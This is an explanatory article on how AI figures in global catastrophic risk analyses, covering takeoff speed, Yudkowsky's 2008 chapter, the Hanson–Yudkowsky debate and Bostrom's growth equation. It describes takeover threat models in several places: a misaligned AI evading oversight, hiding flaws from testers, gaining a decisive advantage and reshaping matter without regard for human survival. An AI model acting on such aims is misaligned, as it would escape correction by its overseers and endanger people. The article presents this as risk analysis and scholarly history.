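# How artificial intelligence figures in global catastrophic risk analyses

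## What a global catastrophic risk analysis is, and what AI takeoff means

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions, and analysts now routinely include artificial intelligence (AI). In a global catastrophic risk analysis, researchers try to work out how one of these hazards could do that much damage, how likely that is, and what would make it less likely. For AI, much of the answer depends on a forecast of how quickly AI systems will improve once they are roughly as able as people. Researchers call this period of improvement the takeoff.

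### How bad is catastrophic?

*Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, finds no single precise definition of "serious harm" in the literature, so analysts who need to measure it choose a numerical threshold. A common one is the death of 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people today. The 1918 influenza, which killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, would not meet it.

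Other analysts set the threshold at the collapse of civilisation, and some set it higher, at existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Extinction is much harder to cause than mass death because a catastrophe would have to reach nearly everyone, in every environment people live in, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. Lost potential covers cases where people survive, such as a collapse with no recovery or a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Deciding what counts as lost potential requires a value judgement about which futures are worth having. Much of the field uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, but his critics think most people would not share his idea of a desirable future.

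The choice of threshold can determine whether an AI scenario counts as a catastrophe. If AI systems ran everything and people lived comfortably but could never take back control, many philosophers would call it an existential catastrophe, even though nobody had died and the 10% test would not be met. An AI-assisted pandemic that killed a billion people would meet the 10% test but might well not be existential, because the survivors could rebuild. Two estimates of "AI risk" are therefore comparable only if they use the same threshold.

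### Four ways to estimate a risk

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) collects 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. The methods behind such claims fall roughly into four groups: counting past events, causal models, expert judgment and scenarios.

When a hazard has a long record, analysts can use it to estimate the risk. Astronomers have traced the orbits of 95% of asteroids wider than a kilometre, and *Extinction of the human species* gives the chance of an impact by one of that size in the coming century as about 1 in 120,000. Geological estimates for supervolcanoes are less precise. They range from one eruption on the scale of Toba, 74,000 years ago, every 60,000 years to one every 6 million. The survival of the human genus so far puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000,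 or about 1 in 8,700 per century. That last figure needs some care, because only a species that has survived can examine its own record, which makes past survival weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and because early humans did not depend on power grids and global food supply.

A causal model breaks a catastrophe into steps and estimates each one. In models of nuclear winter, warheads set cities on fire, smoke blocks sunlight, harvests fail, and people starve. One team estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people this way. Another predicts a less severe outcome because it expects the fires to lift less soot into the atmosphere. Because the steps are separate, readers can see that the teams disagree about the soot.

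Analysts can formalize such models as fault trees, which engineers use to work out how a complex system can fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes how the analyst starts from the failure and reasons back to its causes, joining them with AND gates (every cause must occur) and OR gates (any one is enough). Probabilities multiply through an AND gate, provided each is conditional on the ones before it, and roughly add through an OR gate when they are small. The analyst can also use the tree to find the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause disaster.

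Without a historical record or an agreed model, analysts turn to expert elicitation, the structured collection of probability judgments from specialists. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) treats it as crucial for new AI capabilities, misuse and alignment failures, where no historical data exist. The paper warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure. It favours Bayesian methods, which start with the expert's probability and revise it using test results from actual models.

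A scenario is a detailed account of how events might go, and it need not include a probability. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should use forecasts of advanced AI in the same way. However, scenarios are hard to rank. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds few methods for assigning probabilities to them or comparing their importance, and some analysts conclude that the uncertainty is too deep to quantify.

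### Why nobody can count AI catastrophes

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so analysts cannot calculate their probability from past events. AI adds a further difficulty because the technology is changing. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from the number of deaths AI has caused so far. There are too few deaths for a good trendline, and any trendline would probably give a very low chance of extinction. It would also describe current technology rather than the future systems that people worry about. Asteroid risk does not have this problem, because an asteroid in 2040 will be the same sort of object as one in 1940.

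Estimates for AI therefore come from causal arguments, expert judgment and scenarios, and they inherit a problem that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out. An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the argument is watertight. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

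Suppose an expert calculates a one in a billion chance of catastrophe, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious error. If the chance of catastrophe given such an error is one in a thousand, the possibility of error adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times what the expert reported. Ord and colleagues used safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. Physics arguments are unusually rigorous. Because arguments about future AI are much less so, an argument alone cannot make a tiny probability of AI catastrophe believable. Very high estimates have the same weakness, since they also depend on a chain of reasoning that may be wrong.

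### Three routes from AI to catastrophe

In most analyses, AI causes a catastrophe by one of three routes. The simplest is misuse, in which people who want to do great harm use AI to design a pathogen, attack infrastructure or fight a more destructive war. Misuse does not require AI with general human-level ability, and Sarma and colleagues point out that systems well short of that could already pose significant risks in biology, cybersecurity and persuasion.

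Loss of control is the route that analysts tie most directly to extinction. It means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. It stems from misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers or users want. A highly capable misaligned system might evade human oversight that interferes with its goals. It might also reshape the environment to serve those goals, without regard for whether people survive.

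The remaining route to catastrophe involves existing dangers and institutions. AI can act as a risk amplifier, making existing dangers more likely or worse, for instance by speeding up military escalation or by advancing biotechnology faster than governments can regulate it. People can also gradually hand over so much of the economy and the state to AI that they have little say left in either. No single system has to be malicious or superhuman for this to happen, and the catastrophe may have no clear starting date.

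The boundaries between the three routes are blurry. A pathogen that AI helped to design counts as misuse if a terrorist releases it and as amplification if it leaks from a busy laboratory. The distinction is still useful because the speed of AI progress affects some of these routes more than others.

### Takeoff, and what people confuse with it

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts. The end point is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive domain. The main reason to expect a short takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about a runaway version, the intelligence explosion, in the 1960s. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*,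 an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that does 1% of the work of creating a new AI. Later systems might do 2%, 5% or 50%, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do anything people do, could do all of it, faster and in millions of copies.

A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a given level, which is separate from how fast things move after that. The estimate depends heavily on the level chosen, even when two levels sound nearly alike. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

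Someone can expect AGI very soon and still expect a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that this combination might be the best one available. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a forum post, says that readers predictably take "slow takeoff" to mean that AGI is far away, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes that for a given set of AGI training requirements, a faster takeoff implies that AGI arrives later, because the weaker systems before it did less to speed up its development.

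Continuity describes whether AI ability grows in small steps or in a sudden jump. Continuous progress can still be fast enough to finish within a year. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the research group AI Impacts puts the base rate of large technological jumps low, at least for technologies that are already making progress on the measure in question. That is a reason to expect smooth progress in AI, but people who expect a jump argue that intelligence is an exception, since humans are vastly more successful than other hominids after a change that was small in evolutionary time.

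Diffusion is the spread of a capability through the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably changes society. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a factory. Because diffusion can be slow, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

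### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of slow takeoff that anyone could check against economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Doubling in *n* years requires steady annual growth of 2^(1/*n*) − 1.

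| Time for world output to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 24 years (roughly the current pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

"Slow" therefore means four years of growth at about six times the recent rate. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, similarly describes growth of perhaps 10–30% a year before any further acceleration.

Past economic growth has almost always passed this test. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* searched estimates of world output back to prehistory for any doubling that was not preceded by one at most four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, less certainly because the records are sparse, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first such doubling in about 5,000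 years. In the figures Davidson compiled, none of the five doublings since 1913 was even twice as fast as the one before.

A slow takeoff could still feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a simple case in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and its output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from twice human output to four times. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 1% of human output. The total almost doubles over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff counts as slow. But most of the growth comes at the end. With human output held constant, the economy grows by roughly 2%, 7%, 20% and 50% in those four years, then by 100% in the next. Anyone watching the statistics would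 have perhaps two years of clearly abnormal numbers.

The test measures AI's effect on the economy, and Davidson warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist. In his extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely until a misaligned AGI suddenly takes power, with no sign in the output figures beforehand. He therefore puts more weight on a measure of capability: the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. Bostrom's definition is also based on capability, using the clock time from human-level AI to superintelligence.

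### Why speed matters to a risk estimate

The speed of takeoff affects how much warning people get and how often they can correct their mistakes. In a gradual takeoff, weaker systems misbehave first, in ways that do damage but leave people able to respond, and Davidson expects more people to be paying attention by the time the dangerous systems arrive. Safety research is likely to be most useful on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous, and a fast takeoff leaves little time to study them. If each round of testing and repair had an even chance of removing a fatal flaw, the flaw would survive one round half the time but six rounds less than 2% of the time. This example is optimistic because it assumes that the rounds are independent and that no system hides its flaws from the testers.

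The speed of takeoff also affects how far the leading project gets ahead of its rivals. Rivals can copy progress that takes years, but if it takes weeks, a project with a modest lead may gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for one AI or one group to dominate the world. Analysts who expect that outcome have to examine the motives and competence of a single project, while those who expect many roughly equal projects have to examine how they will compete.

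Most writers conclude that a slower takeoff is safer, and the case is fairly strong for loss of control. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* agrees on balance but finds the advantage less clear-cut than people usually assume, since a slow takeoff means massive economic and social upheaval well before AI becomes superhuman. A slow takeoff also gives more groups time to acquire powerful systems, including some that will want to misuse them. Slow erosion hardly requires a takeoff, so an analyst who worries mainly about that route would lower their risk estimate very little if they learned that progress will be gradual.

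## Yudkowsky's chapter in the 2008 volume Global Catastrophic Risks

In January 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in California, was writing a chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book from Oxford University Press. He looked for major works on AI as a global catastrophic risk and found none to cite. He could build on two earlier texts, a mathematician's argument from the 1960s and a philosopher's catalogue of ways the world might end.

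### Good's argument and Bostrom's catalogue

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this the intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

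Good did not pursue that proviso, and most of his paper is about memory and meaning. He was hopeful on balance, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but admitted that its value might be negative because people might become redundant. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. He also guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Good implicitly assumed the design step can be repeated. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the explosion could die out.

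*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed superintelligence alongside other hazards. It sorted existential disasters into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (people survive but never develop much further), shrieks (an advanced future that is only a sliver of what was possible and desirable) and whimpers (a slow loss of what people value). Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in, and just ahead of engineered pathogens. In his example, someone gives a machine a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, which kills the person who asked. AI also appears among the shrieks, because a small group that controlled the first superintelligence could impose its values on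 everyone else.

Bostrom offered the ranking as a basis for discussion and did not give a separate probability for AI. He thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, and he called this a subjective opinion.

Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) brought together 25 experts on natural catastrophes, nuclear war, terrorism, global warming, biological weapons, totalitarianism, nanotechnology, AI and social collapse. Yudkowsky contributed a 38-page chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He called AI a positive factor as well as a negative one because he thought it could be the best defence against the other dangers in the book.

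### Minds unlike ours

Yudkowsky (2006) starts his draft by warning that the greatest danger of AI is people concluding too early that they understand it. AI researchers had repeatedly made big promises and then failed. He points out that making a star out of hydrogen is hard too, but astronomers have a good reputation because they never promised to make one. He infers that people find it unusually easy to overestimate what they know about AI. They also can't correct their estimates with statistics, as they can for asteroids, or with a precise, well-confirmed model, as they can for physics disasters.

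Yudkowsky thinks this makes AI more worrying. That seems right as an argument against tiny probabilities, for the reason Ord and colleagues gave. It does not support a high probability, though, and he never gives a figure.

He then turns to what an AI would pursue. People predict other people by imagining themselves in their place, which works because all humans have the same basic mental machinery. Humans share this machinery because complex adaptations can evolve only from genes that nearly everyone carries. If an adaptation needed ten genes and each occurred independently in half the population, only one person in 1,024 would have the full set. AI systems need not share any of this machinery. He writes that two AI designs might be "less similar to one another than you are to ...". He cites a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about a superintelligent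 computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. People still tended to give the computer human limitations when they answered questions about the stories or retold them.

Knowing that a system is intelligent is not enough to predict whether it will be kind or hostile. Yudkowsky calls the usual mistake the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, because a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities, but it does not follow that it would. He says pessimists make the same mistake when they argue that nobody should build AI because it could wipe out humanity, without showing that it would have a motive to. He wants researchers to pick out, from the huge space of possible systems, a powerful one whose good effects they can establish in advance. He calls this Friendly AI.

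A common objection was that an advanced AI would rewrite its own code to escape any goal its makers gave it. Yudkowsky replies that being able to change one's motives is different from having a reason to. He says he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently doesn't want people to die.

### Two ways to fail

Yudkowsky divides failed attempts at Friendly AI into philosophical failure, in which people build the wrong thing, and technical failure, in which the system does not work the way its makers think. He acknowledges that the categories are fuzzy and overlap.

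Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure is programming an AI to bring about communism, or any other favourite political system. The early communists wanted a revolution because they believed it would make people happier and shorten their working hours. An AI with happiness as its goal could discover that the plan was not working, but an AI with the plan itself as its goal would carry on regardless.

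Yudkowsky illustrates technical failure with a story that he warns may be apocryphal. Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It then sorted another 100 photographs correctly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The network had learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, because all the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days.

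Yudkowsky saw the same flaw in a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and to make that happiness their basic motive. A weak machine can produce smiles only by doing what people like, but a vastly more powerful one might get the same signal by tiling the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Its makers would see good behaviour throughout development and learn of the fault only when they could no longer correct it.

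### The chain reaction

In 2006 AI had a reputation for slow progress, which made an intelligence explosion hard to take seriously. Yudkowsky answers that the speed of AI research is weak evidence about how fast an AI could progress by doing its own research. Such an AI could improve its own intelligence, whereas people have improved their tools and knowledge for millennia with essentially the same brain.

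Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of further fissions that each fission causes is called *k*. A reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and keeps growing if *k* is above 1. The physicists stacked graphite and uranium in layers, and Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. In the AI version, *k* is the number of further improvements that one self-improvement triggers, and Yudkowsky contrasts a value of 0.9994 with one of 1.0006. He used the comparison again two years later in a blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*.

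A little arithmetic shows why such a small difference matters. One improvement leads to *k* more, which lead to *k*² more, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

With *k* at 0.9994, one improvement leads to about 1,667 in all, and then the process stops. With *k* at 1.0006, there is no limit, and the number of improvements per round doubles about every 1,156 rounds. The physicists took *k* past 1 by adding layers at a steady rate, not by suddenly adding a lot more uranium.

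However, *k* does not measure how long a round takes. 1,156 rounds would take 19 hours if each lasted a minute, but 96 years if each lasted a month. The analogy is therefore a good argument that there could be a threshold, but a fast takeoff also requires short rounds. Yudkowsky expects short rounds because neurons are slow and physics allows a brain a million times faster, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. That speedup applies only to thinking, so an AI that had to train and test a new system before each improvement would also have to wait for the computers to finish.

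Yudkowsky also argues from human evolution that our ancestors became vastly more effective after only gradual changes to their brains. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website of a later book he co-wrote, makes the same point by comparing humans with chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar to ours. In a later exchange about Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, Yudkowsky readily agreed that a nearly critical reactor had existed before the critical one, though only by an hour.

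A fast-thinking AI would still need a way to act on the world. Yudkowsky imagines it developing molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things out of individual molecules, within about a week of learning to predict how proteins fold. He presents this as one conceivable route and says a smarter mind would probably find a better one. With nanotechnology, the AI could rearrange matter to suit its goals. It could harm people without hating them, because they are made of "atoms which it can use for something else".

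Yudkowsky concluded that researchers must solve Friendly AI before anyone builds general AI. They may get no warning, and a method that depends on programmers watching, rewriting or threatening the machine will fail once it is smarter than they are. If the first AI past the threshold determines everyone's future, somebody has to get it right on the first attempt. He thought sharp jumps in AI capability were more likely than not, though he could offer no calculation. He also argued that planning for them was the cautious choice, because preparations for a jump would still be useful if progress was slow, whereas plans that rely on slow progress could fail catastrophically in a jump. This is reasonable as far as it goes, but it overlooks that researchers who prepare for a jump have less time to learn from the weaker systems that slow progress would give them.

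### Which steps need a fast takeoff

The points about the space of possible minds, the cheesecake fallacy and philosophical failure don't depend on how quickly an AI becomes more powerful. Technical failure can happen only if an AI becomes much more powerful than it was during testing, whether that takes a week or thirty years.

The claim that one AI could settle everyone's future weakens if takeoff is slow, and so does the demand for a complete solution on the first attempt. Yudkowsky more or less accepted this. He wrote that if no sharp jump came, it should be possible to switch to making most AIs Friendly, perhaps with laws requiring researchers to report their safety strategies. That would be enough as long as no single unfriendly AI could do catastrophic damage. Rejecting the fast takeoff therefore leaves most of the chapter's case for worrying about misalignment intact, but removes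 its explanation of how one misaligned system could cause extinction.

### Hibbard's reply

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected to a draft of the chapter. He said that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, with one particular algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. He added that even this algorithm can learn to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. He also found a contradiction in the example, which requires an AI that is clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a face.

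He was right that engineers can train a network to avoid that specific mistake. The charge of contradiction is weaker, because an AI could know that a smiley face is not a person and still produce smiley faces if its goal system rewards them. Yudkowsky anticipates this in the chapter when he says that nobody gives the code to the AI to check for errors, because the code is the AI.

By then Hibbard had already revised his 2001 design. In a 2004 version, the system would learn to recognise happiness from people's expressions of agreement, and would learn how to act from the happiness it recognised. This is a better proposal because the standard can keep improving as people correct it. But it works only while their corrections still affect the system, and Yudkowsky was worried about what happens once they no longer do.

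### Hanson and the brain in a basement

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts along with a transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly. Hanson expected machines to take over much of the world's mental work eventually, and Yudkowsky described him as predicting an economy that doubled every month. They disagreed about whether one small project could outgrow the rest of the world or whether the whole economy would speed up together.

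Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be used to improve tools in this way. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

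Hanson also looked at the three times economic growth became a hundred or more times faster, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about equally through farmers taking over land and through their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained something from its early start in the Industrial Revolution but did not conquer the world. Hanson thought the advantage of going first had shrunk mainly because information leaked more easily.

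Yudkowsky replied that the human brain had stayed the same throughout this history. Engelbart's tools helped his team but could not redesign the people in it. Occasionally, Yudkowsky said, a change reached the process of improvement itself, as with sex in evolution or science in human history, and progress sped up. Hanson took this as a prediction and checked it. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming but seems an unlikely cause of it, and scientific thinking had appeared in many places without producing an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky said Hanson was reading too much into his remarks. Hanson then asked why, if such changes had not caused past accelerations, anyone should expect the next one to. This fair question left Yudkowsky relying more on the internal logic of self-improvement than on history.

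By 2011 Yudkowsky and Hanson had found a more specific disagreement, about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, and guessed that AI researchers needed about ten more deep insights. Hanson thought it was mostly content. He compared the brain to New York, which is powerful because it is full of people doing particular things. A better-planned city in the desert would attract few of them. He thought an AI in a basement would start far behind humanity and somehow have to acquire what people already know. He still gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance and was glad someone was working on it.

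Yudkowsky (2013) recast the dispute in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* as an open question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Bostrom later expressed a similar question as an equation.

### What the 2008 conference believed

The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, held a conference to go with the volume from 17 to 20 July 2008, and the organisers passed round an informal survey. It asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported these medians:

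| Cause of deaths | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All causes | – | – | 19% |

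Participants rated AI among the less likely causes of a million deaths but tied for the most likely cause of extinction. Their median estimates for AI killing a billion people and for AI causing extinction were the same, whereas for natural pandemics the extinction estimate was a hundredth of the billion-death estimate. This suggests that participants imagined AI killing either everyone or comparatively few people, as would be expected if they had in mind Yudkowsky's kind of scenario rather than AI-assisted terrorism or war.

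The survey is weak evidence about the actual risk. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results with a grain of salt. They don't report how many people answered, and they left out blank responses, which would raise the medians if some blanks meant zero. The participants had also chosen to attend a four-day event on global catastrophes that began with the book's launch and had Yudkowsky among its speakers. The survey does show that by 2008 people in this small field took AI at least as seriously as nuclear war as an extinction risk. They rated AI level with nanotechnology weapons, and the nanotechnology they feared has not arrived, which shows how much such judgments depend on when they are made.

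### The chapter and the AI that followed

Yudkowsky was right to worry that researchers might produce powerful AI by accumulating techniques that worked, without deeply understanding the result. Companies now train neural networks whose inner workings their own engineers only partly understand. The kind of technical failure he described is also familiar, because models often score well in ways their designers did not intend. Hibbard's 2004 scheme closely resembles the current practice of training a reward model on human ratings and then using it to train a chatbot.

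The smiley-face example has held up less well, because language models usually understand what people mean by an instruction, and they learn this long before they could control anything like a galaxy. The remaining problem is whether a system will act on what it understands.

Good predicted how people would build AI more accurately in 1965 than Yudkowsky did in 2006. Good expected vast artificial neural networks that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. Yudkowsky compared early hopes for neural networks trained by backpropagation to alchemy. Today's models are trained by that method. He was criticising researchers who expected intelligence to appear without knowing why it should, and that criticism still applies. But he also thought such methods were unsuited to Friendly AI, and he hoped for designs that people could understand well enough to prove things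 about them.

Hanson's view has held up better than Yudkowsky's on whether a small project in a basement could suddenly outpace the rest of the world. Today's models got much of their ability from enormous quantities of human writing, which is close to what Hanson meant by content. Large companies build them, sell access to them and copy one another's methods, and their rivals are typically months behind. In Yudkowsky's favor, a few general techniques achieved a great deal once developers had enough data and computing power. AI also now does part of the work of improving AI, so the feedback loop that he and Good described has started, though people are still part of it. The 2008 debate cannot settle how fast this loop will run, and later researchers have built models to estimate that.

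Yudkowsky's biggest mistake was about hardware. He wrote that the raw materials for AI were already everywhere, even in wristwatches and dishwashers, and that only a lack of knowledge separated humanity from the danger. He thought AI, unlike nuclear weapons, would need no large, visible installations, so he saw little use in regulating supercomputers, although he granted that governments could probably control a small number of very expensive machines. But the most capable models are now trained in huge data centres that governments can find and inspect, using scarce, specialised chips.

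## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the case for a fast takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff mostly by analogy, Hanson to economic history and Yudkowsky to nuclear reactors. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) expressed the speed of takeoff as an equation and built a complete account of AI catastrophe around it, in which AI improves so quickly that one project leaves all the others behind. The resulting system has goals that nobody intended and pursues them at humanity's expense. Bostrom gave no probability for this outcome. He warned in his preface that many of his points were probably wrong, but thought it would be worse to assume that people could safely ignore superintelligence for now.

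### Minutes, years or centuries

Bostrom measures a takeoff from when a machine matches an ordinary adult in general intellectual ability to when it reaches "strong superintelligence", a level far above the combined ability of all humanity. The same takeoff would be shorter if it were measured only to the point when a machine outdoes the best individual humans.

| Takeoff | Duration | How people could respond |
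|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try several approaches in turn, train experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use existing institutions and systems, with no time to build new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Rely on whatever they prepared beforehand |

Bostrom admits that no change in history has been both as large and as quick as a fast or moderate takeoff would be. The Industrial Revolution took decades, and the spread of farming took millennia. He still concludes that a slow takeoff is the least likely of the three.

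Experts at the time were less sure of a fast takeoff. *The Intelligence Explosion*, a blog post about the book, reports a survey of how soon they expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI. The combined estimates were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within 30 years, which gives a takeoff lasting days at most a 10% chance. Most of the probability falls between two and 30 years, a range that includes Bostrom's moderate takeoffs and the faster of his slow ones.

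### The growth equation

Bostrom's equation is:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

or d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, meaning the effort needed for each unit of progress. The equation is close to being true by definition, so it predicts nothing until someone makes assumptions about *O* and *R*. Bostrom himself calls it merely qualitative as long as nobody has specified how to measure intelligence.

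Optimisation power comes from the system itself, the project's staff and the rest of the world. At first nearly all of it comes from people, and human effort grows as a promising system attracts money and researchers. If the system becomes capable enough, it eventually contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Bostrom calls this point the crossover. After it, every gain in ability adds to the effort that produces the next gain.

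Suppose a system past the crossover does all the work of improving itself, and its optimisation power equals its intelligence (*O* = *I*). Let its intelligence start at 1 and initially grow at a rate of 1 per year. Its growth after that depends on recalcitrance.

If recalcitrance stays at 1, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence (*R* = *I*), the extra effort and difficulty cancel out, so d*I*/d*t* = 1 and intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance is inversely proportional to intelligence (*R* = 1/*I*), then d*I*/d*t* = *I*². Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a single year.

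| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after *t* years | Time taken by the first three doublings | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with intelligence | 1 + *t* | 1, 2 and 4 years | 999 years |
| Stays constant | e^*t* | 8.3 months each | 6.9 years |
| Falls as intelligence rises | 1/(1 − *t*) | 6, 3 and 1.5 months | Just under 1 year |

All three systems start out improving at the same speed, so an observer could not tell from early progress which one they were watching. No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, and Bostrom points out that the falling pattern would have to stop as a system approached the physical limits of information processing.

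The differences are smaller when recalcitrance changes only a little. A thousandfold gain in intelligence would take about ten years if recalcitrance doubled over the course of that gain, and about five if it halved. The starting speed also matters. If intelligence initially grew by 1 per day instead of 1 per year, a thousandfold gain would take a week with constant recalcitrance and less than three years even in the straight-line case. Forecasting takeoff speed therefore requires knowing both the trend in recalcitrance and how long each round of improvement takes. Bostrom thinks doublings could take seconds if the system only had to change its software, but would take longer if it had to build new computers.

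Bostrom gives a worked example, meant as an illustration rather than a forecast, in which recalcitrance falls. Before the crossover, people apply a constant effort and the system's capacity doubles every 18 months. After the crossover, the system contributes effort too. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, capacity has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and it becomes infinite at 18 months.

### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

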